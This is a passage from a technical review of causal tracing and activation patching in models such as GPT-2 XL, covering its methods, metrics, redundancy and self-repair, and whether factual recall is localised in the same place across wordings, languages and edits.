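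These layers belong to the late site, which Meng and colleagues also placed around layer 32, so here the change of method altered the size of the effect but not its location. The results changed more at the subject's tokens. When Li and Janson restored nine attention outputs at a time, the scores with noise were slightly positive from layer 0 to layer 30, while with the constant, layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30 stood out. Early attention may therefore matter more in GPT-2 XL than the original traces suggested.

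Token replacement and trained constants don't fully remove the problem of unnatural states. Even if both prompts are ordinary sentences, the restored run combines a state about the Eiffel Tower with other states about Kinkakuji Temple, a mixture that no real sentence would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push internal states away from the model's normal ones. They distinguish harmless shifts, which don't affect behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways that are normally dormant. Researchers can't tell from a tracing score alone which kind of shift produced it.

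Kulumba and colleagues may have run into this problem. In their noise experiments, restoring the MLP output of a single layer between 5 and 30 lowered the French score, typically by 5% to 20% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. They attribute this to a mismatch between the clean output and the corrupted activations around it, and don't take it as evidence that those layers suppress French.

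### How many layers to restore together

Hase and colleagues restored five MLP outputs at a time, while Meng and colleagues restored ten. Park and Jo traced models with about 30 layers, in which a window of ten layers covers about a third of the network.

To see what the window itself contributes, Zhang and Nanda restored each MLP layer of GPT-2 XL separately and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. They compared each sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together, using noise and probability as Meng and colleagues had done:

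| Layers in the window | Peak when restored together, relative to the sum of single-layer effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 times |
| 5 | 1.75 times |
| 10 | 1.59 times |

The single-layer results had only a weak peak, at layer 15. Larger windows made it look more pronounced.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons. The first is that restoring a window of layers blocks damaged information. If we restore only layer 15, the MLPs at layers 16 to 19 still take in a partly damaged state, and their outputs carry some of that damage forward. If we restore layers 15 to 19 together, we replace those outputs with clean ones too. The combined score then includes the benefit of keeping the damage out, which no single-layer test can fully measure.

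The second reason is that several layers may do one job together. If each layer adds part of what the model needs to produce "Seattle", and later layers respond only when most of it is there, restoring one part has little effect.

The probability scale could also contribute. Suppose the corrupted run gives the right answer a probability of 1%, and restoring any one of five layers doubles the answer's odds. Restoring one layer raises the probability to about 2%, so the five separate gains add up to roughly 5 percentage points. Restoring all five multiplies the odds by 32 and raises the probability to about 24%, a gain of 23 points, even though each layer still only doubles the odds. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% across their combinations of metric, corruption method and window size.

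If many layers contribute jointly to recall, restoring them together is a reasonable test, and adding up their individual effects would underestimate their combined effect. But a peak plotted at layer 17 then comes from restoring the ten layers around it, so it is poor evidence about layer 17 itself. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using windows only if the effects are too small. Single layers are sometimes enough, as when Lu and colleagues needed no window at the last token of the prompt.

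### Probability or logit difference

The metric affects which token looks important. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token of the prompt, five layers at a time. They summed the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
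| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio above 1 means that the last subject token has a larger effect than the middle tokens. With noise, changing the metric from probability to logit difference is enough to give the middle tokens the larger effect.

By either metric, though, token replacement points more strongly to the last subject token than noise does. So although replacement weakens the evidence for particular middle layers, it strengthens the evidence for this token. The ratios don't directly measure the middle-layer peak, because they include the first few layers, where restoring MLP outputs has a large effect in GPT-2 whatever the task.

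Measuring effects by probability likely favours the last token because it shrinks small effects. When the right answer's probability starts near zero, a small rise in its logit hardly changes that probability, while a large rise changes it a great deal. This makes a few strong sites stand out and many weaker ones nearly disappear.

The same compression can hide components that lower the probability of the right answer. In the task with John and Mary, two attention heads are known to push the model away from the correct name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for a harmful head meant about −0.027. After token replacement, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so a head could reach the threshold only by driving that probability almost to zero. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so the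 test missed it. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the answer's probability fell to 0.0005 and the test missed both heads. Logit difference, which has no such floor, still detected them.

The limit is severe in some factual traces. In the Space Needle example, damaging the name lowers the probability of "Seattle" to 0.001, so a component that suppresses the right answer could show an effect of at most a tenth of a percentage point. The corrupted probability in the original study averaged 8.47%, so such a component could show a larger effect on average.

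Dividing by a small probability causes the opposite problem. Zhang and Nanda examined a metric from earlier work on arithmetic that divides the gain by the answer's probability in the corrupted run. That probability is usually tiny after token replacement, so the division magnifies small differences between layers into an extremely sharp peak. Dividing the gain by the total loss is safer, but the result becomes unstable when the loss is small, so Park and Jo excluded facts with a clean probability below 0.1 when they compared models at matched confidence.

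Zhang and Nanda generally recommend logit difference, which controls for components with a broad effect. For example, a head that raises the score of every name equally doesn't change the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John".

How well a logit difference measures recall depends on the wrong answer used for comparison. Lu and colleagues used, for example, the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Milan" as the wrong answer. Any internal state that suggests an American road could widen the gap between "Virginia" and "Milan" without the model recalling where this road is. The gap can also widen because the wrong answer's score falls. Lu and colleagues checked this for their chosen expert in Qwen3. Of the rise in logit difference, 0.394 came from a higher score for the right answer and 0.069 from a lower score for the wrong one. This breakdown is easy to do and makes a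 logit difference much more informative.

### Which words to damage

Tracing can find only components that handle the information the corruption removes. In the task with John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda first corrupted the second "John", which tells the model which name to avoid. No combination of corruption method and metric then found more than one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first mentions of both names instead, almost every combination found all three. But these tests no longer detected the earlier heads that direct the name movers' attention, although those heads also matter for the task.

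Factual tracing normally damages the subject and leaves the rest of the prompt intact. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it therefore tracks information about the Space Needle through the network and reveals much less about how the model works out that the prompt asks for a city. If the words "is in the city of" were damaged instead, the important states could not be at "Needle", because later words don't affect the states there.

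If the noise covers only the subject, the last subject token is also the last damaged token, so it might stand out simply because the damage ends there. Meng and colleagues tested this by also adding noise to the token after the subject. The effects became somewhat smaller, which they attributed to the model losing some of its ability to read the relation. But the peak stayed at the last subject token, and the MLP layers there still had a pronounced effect.

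## Can a state restore the answer without being its cause, or be a cause and go unseen?

A high score in causal tracing shows that restoring the state was enough to bring back some of the answer while the rest of the network was still working from a damaged name. It doesn't show that the model needs that state when nothing is damaged. To test that, one has to run the model on the clean prompt, replace the state with its value from a corrupted run, and see how much of the answer disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient, corrupting it tests whether it is necessary, and neither result implies the other.

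### A network with two components

Suppose that just two components, A and B, carry information about the Space Needle to the end of the prompt, and that neither affects the other. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.9 when both are clean and 0.1 when both are corrupted, so the total effect is 0.8. The network might combine them in any of these ways:

| How A and B combine | Probability with only one clean | Effect of restoring one | Effect of removing one |
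|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If either component is enough to produce the answer, restoring either one alone in a causal trace recovers the full total effect of 0.8, so the two indirect effects add up to 1.6. A researcher who had traced only A would probably conclude that the fact depends on it, although the undamaged model can recall the fact without A. If both components are necessary, restoring either one alone recovers nothing, yet removing either one from the undamaged model destroys the answer. The indirect effects add up to the total effect only when each component contributes a fixed amount regardless of the other's state.

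Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, treat the gap between the two tests as a quantity of its own, the interaction:

I = P(clean) − P(A restored) − P(A removed) + P(corrupted)

The effect of removing A equals the effect of restoring A plus I. In the example, I is −0.8 when either component alone is enough, +0.8 when both are necessary, and 0 when each adds half. A standard causal trace measures three of these four probabilities but never P(A removed), so it can't show whether I is large.

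Interactions can easily arise in transformers because the residual stream carries information around every component. Later layers receive a mixture of what the component wrote and what bypassed it, and they generally respond to that mixture nonlinearly. If they responded linearly, there would be no interaction.

### Redundant causes

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects these failures to an old problem in philosophy. Most causal methods in interpretability rely on a counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this theory, one event depends on another if it happens when the other does and would not have happened without it.

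Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would shatter it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, or without Billy's, so the breaking depends on neither throw, although it would be odd to say that neither caused it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first, they call it preemption, because her throw broke the bottle and Billy's did nothing, but the bottle would have broken without her.

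The distinction matters for tracing because the two cases can produce identical scores. If A and B both contain "Seattle" in the clean run, and a later attention head reads B only when A is damaged, then removing either one leaves the answer intact. Restoring B in a corrupted run recovers the whole answer, because A is still damaged and the head reads B. B gets a perfect score even though it contributed nothing to the original answer. To detect this, a researcher would have to check what the later head reads in the clean run.

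Some backups are even harder to find. Suppose B outputs nothing unless A fails. B is then inactive in the clean run, so restoring its saved value from that run has no effect, and neither does removing B from the run. A researcher can detect B only by removing A first.

### Chains of causes

Mueller's other problem is that counterfactual dependence is not always transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker wouldn't have ducked without the boulder, and wouldn't have survived without ducking. But the hiker's survival didn't depend on the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger.

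Researchers could make the same mistake by combining two results about recall. One experiment might show that an early attention layer changes the state at "Needle", and another that the state at "Needle" changes the answer. It doesn't follow that the attention layer changes the answer. It may alter only parts of the state that don't affect the answer, or have a second effect that cancels the first.

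Mueller cites conditions from Joseph Halpern under which the inference is valid. The middle link must lie on every path from the first to the last, and the first must be able to produce every value the middle one can take. Single neurons and attention heads are unlikely to meet these conditions. The entire residual stream after a layer might, but a causal trace usually restores it at only one token, and information still flows through the others.

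A component can also matter to an intermediate step while having little measurable effect on the output. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small model that can continue numbered lists. Earlier work had found a feature at layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but had found nothing that influenced this feature. When Mueller measured effects on the feature instead of on the answer, earlier features that influenced it appeared, including detectors for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. Causal tracing scores every state by its effect on the final answer, so it could miss steps like these.

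Heimersheim and Nanda describe a simpler way that restoration can miss the early steps of a computation. In their invented circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Removing components one at a time identifies the head, the neuron and both embeddings, but restoring them one at a time identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean value already includes the results of the earlier steps, while restoring the head's output alone doesn't help because the neuron also needs "Peace", which is still corrupted. The peak at the last subject token could be high for the same reason, since a restored state there includes the results of every earlier layer.

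### Self-repair in factual recall

When Mueller wrote in 2024, researchers had found cases of preemption in language models through experiments on self-repair, but no cases of exact, simultaneous overdetermination. Mueller thought that when components have similar effects, those effects usually add together, which would make each component detectable.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it during factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with that layer's output on other prompts. They then compared how much the layer directly contributed to the logit of the model's top answer with how far that logit fell after the replacement. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the contribution, although one would expect it to be at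 least as large, since replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers.

After McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, later layers compensated in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer down, pushed it down less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At one of these, layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the compensation to the removed layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variance.

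McGrath and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with an output y = x + f. Normally x = u and f = 0, so x supplies the whole output. If removing x makes f jump to u, y doesn't change, and the test assigns x no importance. Earlier researchers suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. But DeepMind trained the model in this study without dropout, so that can't be the full explanation.

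These measurements are from the last token of the prompt, so they concern the late site. They don't show how much the MLP layers at the last subject token compensate for one another.

Tracing is probably less vulnerable to backups than removal is, because noise in the subject's embeddings damages everything the model computes from them, including any backup that relies on the name. But in both tests, later layers can partly cancel the effect being measured. If restoring a state adds 1 to the logit for "Seattle" and this causes later layers to subtract 0.7, the trace shows only the remaining 0.3.

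Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and used general training text instead of factual prompts. They tested models of several sizes from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. If a head contributed 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowered that logit by only 0.2, they counted the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair when they removed many of the heads in later layers, one at a time, even though this removed much less of the network than McGrath and colleagues had.

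The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token, even for one head. Sometimes it overshot, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct contributions, the size of the contribution had no clear relationship to the effect of removing the head. So scaling up all removal scores by the same factor can't correct them. Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about missing the most important components, because a few components matter far more than the rest and should still stand out after partial repair. Repair is more of a problem for judging components of borderline importance.

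Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from a backup. This step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution. They traced another part of the repair to a small number of MLP neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less once it is removed.

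### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup switching on is usually an opposing component easing off. They had four models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) judge whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues shifted these neurons step by step from their normal value to the value they take for the opposite verdict. At each step they measured the contribution E of later components:

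E = b + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal, from +1 (normal) to −1 (reversed), b is what the component contributes when the signal is zero, and γ is its fixed sensitivity to the signal. Of the 81 components tested, 68 followed a line with a clear slope, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on would stay flat until the signal fell past some threshold. Of those 68, 52 had a negative γ, so they offset the main signal even in a normal run. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well.

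This is good evidence about the shape of the response, but it covers only one task. The central neurons push the model towards words such as "true" or "false", so they may act only after the model has recalled the fact.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes backups as dormant, but its measurements also show a gradual response. In the task with John and Mary, removing GPT-2 Small's three name-copying heads, the name movers, lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a bigger gap in small transformers trained on tasks such as reversing and sorting sequences, where removing one group of components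 did 14 times the damage predicted from individual removals.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran both tests on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small in the same name task. One name mover had the largest restoration effect of any head, 2.58 in logit difference, but a removal effect of only 0.29. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 by removal, but only one did by restoration. A method that only restores, as causal tracing does, would have missed most of them.

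The two rankings agreed closely when the clean and corrupted prompts were very similar, such as when one word changed from singular to plural. They agreed much less when the prompts differed more. In GPT-2 XL, the rank correlation fell to 0.10 on a task about completing dates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not test factual recall or random noise. But they proved that the interaction can be larger when the internal states change more, and the noise in causal tracing changes them a lot.

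### Running both tests and combining components

Mueller recommends testing both whether restoring a component recovers the answer and whether removing it loses the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) does too, because a patching result alone shows only that a set of components can control a behaviour, and others might control it equally well. If restoring a component recovers the answer but removing it does no harm, the component is probably redundant. If removing it loses the answer but restoring it doesn't recover the answer, it probably works only in combination with others.

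Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this idea to sort the connections between components in GPT-2 Small. On the name task, the connections they classified as interchangeable came almost entirely from components with the same function, while those they classified as jointly necessary typically came from components with different functions, as we would expect if the classification were right. The classification depends on both searches keeping a similar number of connections, because otherwise some connections whose effects simply add together are misclassified. Compared with removal alone, using both tests helped find alternative routes, so deleting the resulting circuit did more damage to the model's behaviour, but the circuit did not reproduce that behaviour any better.

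Park and Jo found that, for factual recall, setting MLP outputs to zero ranked the layers much as restoring them did. This is the best reassurance available, because it makes the early site unlikely to be just a backup that the undamaged models never use. But they tested ten layers at a time, so their results show little about how the layers within each group work together.

Averages can hide the difference between redundancy and joint necessity. Suppose that either A or B alone is enough for half of the facts in a sample, and both are necessary for the other half. The average effect is 0.4 for restoring A and 0.4 for removing it, the same as if each component contributed half of the effect for every fact. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, handles this better by recording whether the chosen components pass each test on each example, and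 how often they pass both. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) make the related objection that summarising an interaction with one signed number mixes up redundancy and synergy.

Finding backups that are silent in the clean run requires a different method. Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head both with the name movers in place and without them, then ranked heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 for ordinary single removals. But the method works only if one already knows which heads to remove first. When they started by removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40.

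Testing every component individually in both ways can still miss the whole mechanism. Suppose the model needs information from both "Space" and "Needle", and has two routes for each word. Restoring any one route doesn't help recover the answer, because information from the other word is still missing. Removing any one route doesn't affect the answer either, because the same word has another route. To find the routes, researchers would have to restore one for each word together, or remove both for the same word.

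Trying every combination is not practical. The 48 MLP layers at a single token of GPT-2 XL form 1,128 pairs, 17,296 sets of three and about 281 trillion sets of any size. Restoring a window of layers tests only sets of adjacent layers. To choose which other combinations to test, researchers need some prior idea of which components work together.

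## Does tracing find the same place for every way of asking about a fact?

If every wording of the Seattle fact depended on one internal state, restoring that state should have a strong effect in all of the fact's traces. The averages in the original study can't show whether it does, because they combine a thousand prompts and don't compare different wordings of the same fact.

### Rewording the Eiffel Tower fact

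Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, present a program for running traces and edits without writing code. To demonstrate it, they traced a few reworded facts in GPT-2 XL and noted the layer that each trace picked out:

| Prompt | Answer | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
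| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | Seattle | 14 |

Six prompts about two facts are enough to show that the peak can move when the wording changes. They don't show how often it moves, or that the model uses a different mechanism for each wording. Benz and colleagues mention similar patterns for other facts but give no counts, and they say that firm conclusions would need a much deeper investigation. Fresh noise on the same prompt might also move the peak by a few layers, especially if neighbouring layers score almost as high. All six peaks are in the same broad region, and they differ no more between the two facts than between wordings of the same fact.

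Two of the Eiffel Tower prompts are identical up to the word "Tower", so the clean states at the tower's name are the same in both at every layer, yet their peaks are four layers apart. This difference must come from the noise or from how later tokens use the states, not from what the model looks up at the name.

When "downtown" was the last word of a Space Needle prompt, "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-ranked tokens in the residual stream at layer 2 or 3. When "downtown" came earlier in the sentence, this early sign of "Seattle" disappeared. Benz and colleagues suspect that the model simply associates "downtown" with "Seattle". A new wording can therefore also supply a clue, so two traces may differ because the model is partly relying on a word association in one of them instead of recalling the fact.

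### Recall, heuristics and guesses

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) sorted prompts by how the model probably reached its answer, then traced each group. They had examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL is known to complete correctly. Of these, 510 probably encouraged the model to use a heuristic, and 365 were about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact.

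For their own dataset, they wrote each question in at least five ways. They called an answer confident if it was among the model's top three for five or more wordings. They also looked for shortcuts. Did the answer overlap with the subject's name? Did the model associate the person's name with that country? Did it give the same answer when "She" replaced the name? Using these checks, they built four groups:

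| Group | How they chose the prompts | Where restoration had most effect in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Confident, correct answers about well-known subjects, with no shortcut found | A clear peak in the middle layers at the last subject token |
| Heuristics | Confident answers about invented subjects, with one shortcut found | Several similar peaks, at the subject's tokens and at the end of the prompt |
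| Guesswork | Answers of the right kind, such as a city, that changed with the wording | Late layers at the end of the prompt, with a smaller rise at the last subject token |
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentences whose next word is not a fact | No single peak in the early or middle layers |

Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts from each group, and also a mixture of 330 exact-recall, 340 heuristic and 330 guesswork prompts. The mixture's average showed the familiar peak at the last subject token, although two thirds of its prompts came from groups without that pattern. For example, if a state recovers 40% of the loss for a third of the prompts and 10% for the rest, its average is 20%, which may still be the highest value in the grid.

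These results support part of the original account, because the early site was clearest where the model was most likely to be recalling a fact. But they mean we can't infer much about a particular prompt from an average peak. Sorting the prompts also has limits, because Saynova and colleagues found that their results varied with the probability of the answer even within a group. With tracing alone, they couldn't rule out that the method just works differently on weaker predictions.

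Their exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL contains 1,322 prompts about 191 facts, or about seven wordings per fact. They averaged over all of these prompts, but the same data could be used to compare the wordings of each fact directly.

### Grammar has its own neurons

Researchers can also test what localisation shows by applying it to something other than facts, as Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did with grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* The thesis is that models recall facts from MLP weights that work like a key-value memory. Its name comes from a 2022 paper in which Dai and colleagues used gradients to trace each fact to a handful of "knowledge neurons".

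Niu and colleagues used the same gradient method on sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where the model has to choose between "those" and "that". In BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, they found one neuron for plural and another for singular. The method identified the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that". By their measures, grammar was about as localised as facts, and both were in the upper layers.

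A small set of important neurons is therefore not a sign that a model stores a fact in them. Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require them. Switching off the neurons for grammatical number reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. The evidence for such patterns is good, but whether a reliable pattern counts as knowledge depends partly on the definition of knowledge.

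Causal tracing separated grammar from facts better than the gradient method did. In traces of grammatical choices, Niu and colleagues could not distinguish separate early and late sites. This fits the absence of an early peak in ordinary text and suggests that tracing does not produce an early site for every prompt. However, they report that many factual traces also lack the two sites, which is hard to reconcile with one location for all facts.

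### Synonyms and reversed statements

Niu and colleagues also used ROME to change facts in GPT-2 XL and then asked about them in other ways. After they changed the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada", and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

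In tests on larger sets of facts, at least 96% of edits to GPT-2 XL worked on the original prompt. Only 24% to 25% carried over to the reversed statement, and 52% when the new answer had to take another form, such as "linguist" instead of "linguistics". The carry-over rates were slightly higher in Llama 2, at about 33% and 58%.

These failures are weaker evidence about how the model stores the original fact than they may seem. ROME makes one change to one layer, and the new association may be narrower than the one the model learned in training. An edit to "toothache" could fail to change the model's answers about "tooth pain" because the model stores the two separately or because the edit was too specific.

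Meng and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-2 XL stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from its reverse, so changing both takes two edits. Tracing could hardly find the same state for both, because the reversed prompt contains "Seattle" and not "Space Needle". At most, the two prompts might use the same weights.

Language models that learn "A is B" often can't recall that B is A, a failure known as the reversal curse. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examines models that were trained to answer in both directions. In their MLP layers, the representation of a fact was far from that of its reverse, which suggests that the models store the two directions separately. This evidence is indirect, because different representations could still depend on the same weights.

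Evidence from larger models suggests the opposite. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. When the questions were multiple-choice, the reversed ones were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. The paper concludes that the models hold the two-way association but can't always recall it. But a one-way association might be enough to answer the reversed multiple-choice questions. A model that knows only that Canada's capital is Ottawa can pick "Canada" from a list by checking each country's capital in turn.

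### The subject or the fact?

The model usually hasn't processed the question by the last subject token, so the state there may be used for every question about the subject. Editing results suggest something like this. In an example from *Precise Localization of Memories*, a model edited to name Los Angeles as the next host of the Olympic Games also answered "Los Angeles" when asked about the previous host.

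The paper measured this with questions that nearly all kept the subject and changed the relation. After a ROME edit, GPT-J kept its original answer on only 37% of one set of these questions and 33% of another. So methods guided by causal tracing respond mainly to the subject and hardly to the relation. The paper attributes this to imprecise localisation. Its own method, which selects individual neurons by their contribution to the answer, kept 84% and 54% of answers unchanged. But that method also trains the edit differently, so the choice of neurons may not explain the whole improvement.

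In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) traced 1,207 statements after adding noise to the relation instead of the subject. The strong effects moved to the relation's own tokens and the end of the prompt, and attention became more important. They infer that models store relations and subjects separately. The shift in effects is weak evidence for this, because noise in words after the subject never reaches the subject's states.

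Their editing results are more informative. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits made through the subject worked on 99.9% of subject-based tests and 96.1% of relation-based ones. Edits made through the relation worked on 99.99% of relation-based tests but only 27.9% of subject-based ones. This suggests that the two kinds of edit don't change one shared record of the fact, because we would then expect each to carry over equally well.

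The best candidates so far for a common factor are neurons tied to a subject as a whole. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* found entity neurons that stayed the same across most misspellings of "Barack Obama", across variants of "FBI" and across the name of Paris in several languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. But some may respond to a word more than to an entity. The same neuron ranked first for both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and another ranked first for both Troy and Helen of Troy.

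### The same fact in several languages

Translation changes almost every word of a prompt, so it is a harder test than rewording. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) ran causal traces on three multilingual models. EuroLLM and mT5 had an early site at the last subject token, and the pattern was very similar across languages. XGLM had no early MLP site, even in English.

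Similar averages could come from separate stores for each language in the same layers. Fierro and colleagues therefore took the state at the end of an English prompt and inserted it into a prompt in another language. The model then answered the English prompt's question in English, but about the subject of the second prompt. They conclude that the model represents subjects in much the same way across languages, but that the step that produces the answer depends on the language.

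*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) supports this with a different intervention. Blending the internal states for one fact in two languages kept the answer correct and changed only the language of the output. If the two states had encoded the fact in unrelated ways, the blend would probably not have produced the correct answer.

### No common factor, or one that a single trace can't see?

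These results could mean that the model has a separate route to "Seattle" for each kind of question, with no common factor. They could also mean that a common factor exists, but that tracing one prompt can't isolate it from whatever else helps with that prompt. Two wordings could share a broad range of useful layers and still peak at different ones.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, offer the most direct evidence for separate routes. They used gradient-based methods, not causal tracing, to find the important neurons for each wording of a fact, and then measured the overlap:

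overlap = neurons found for at least two wordings ÷ neurons found for any wording

A fact counted as inconsistent if the overlap between the neurons found for its different wordings fell below a threshold. Three methods of finding the neurons all classed the same 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B. The average overlap for inconsistent facts was only about 3%. In LLaMA3-8B, erasing the neurons found for one wording of an inconsistent fact had a success score of 0.34 on that wording but only 0.04 on other wordings. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30.

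That is a real difference, but the erasures mostly failed even on the original wording, so the chosen neurons were probably only part of the mechanism. Redundancy could also produce low overlap. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2024), by the same group, reports that different neurons can store the same fact, so a search might pick one set for one wording and an equally good set for another.

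*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) provides the best evidence for a common factor. It describes models that learned 300 invented facts only as plain statements. When all the other facts in that stage of training were also plain statements, the models could produce none of the 300 in a list format. When 20% of the facts in that stage also appeared as various kinds of request, accuracy on the list format rose to 74%, even though none of the 300 were in that 20% and the training had never used the list format. Extra paraphrases in statement form barely helped.

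The models had evidently learned a general way to retrieve facts and could apply it to facts they had seen only as statements. This is hard to explain if each form of question needs its own copy of each fact. But the models saw the requests and the statements in the same stage of training, so the requests may also have changed how the models stored the statements. The experiment doesn't show where in the network the shared part is.

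To find it, one could take facts that a model recalls reliably and trace each in many wordings, languages and tasks. A state's shared score would be its lowest score on any of these prompts:

shared score = minimum over prompts of (indirect effect ÷ total effect)

A few prompts can make an average high, but the minimum is high only if the state helps with all of them. The minimum first needs to be compared with repeated traces of the same prompt, because noise alone lowers it. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, gives an example of such noise. In one test, the sets of important connections found before and after rewording the instructions overlapped by 74.9%. Two halves of the same data overlapped by only 65% to 70%, so the differences after rewording may not reflect a real change.

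The second comparison is with other facts. Most factual traces have an early site, so traces for two wordings of the Seattle fact will agree to some extent just because both are about facts. If they agree no more with each other than with traces for prompts about the Space Needle's height, the shared state belongs to the subject, not the fact.

One could then test the candidate states directly by saving a state from one wording and using it to repair a damaged run of another. The wordings must differ before the subject's name, or the two states will be identical anyway. One would also need to remove the candidate from undamaged runs, including runs on kinds of question not used to find it. If all the questions depend on a shared state, the borrowed state should work nearly as well as the prompt's own, and removing the candidate should harm recall for every kind of question. If they use separate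 routes, both effects should fade as the questions become less alike. Finding no state common to all the wordings would not be enough to show that the routes are separate, because components can be redundant, so one would also have to remove them in groups.

Researchers have carried out parts of this programme, mostly on tasks other than factual recall, and the results conflict:

- *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found almost no overlap between the connections GPT-2 Small used for two groups of sentence templates, although both tested whether a verb agrees with its subject.
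- *Query Circuits* (2025) compared sets of up to 500 connections for rewordings of one prompt about names, and found 66 that appeared in every set.
- *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that two styles of prompt shared 73% of the attention heads specific to a task.

Elhelo and colleagues did the closest work on facts, but they searched for components specific to one task, not shared ones. None of these studies traces the same facts across wordings, languages and tasks and then removes what the traces have in common.

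## Is the layer that tracing picks out the best one to edit?

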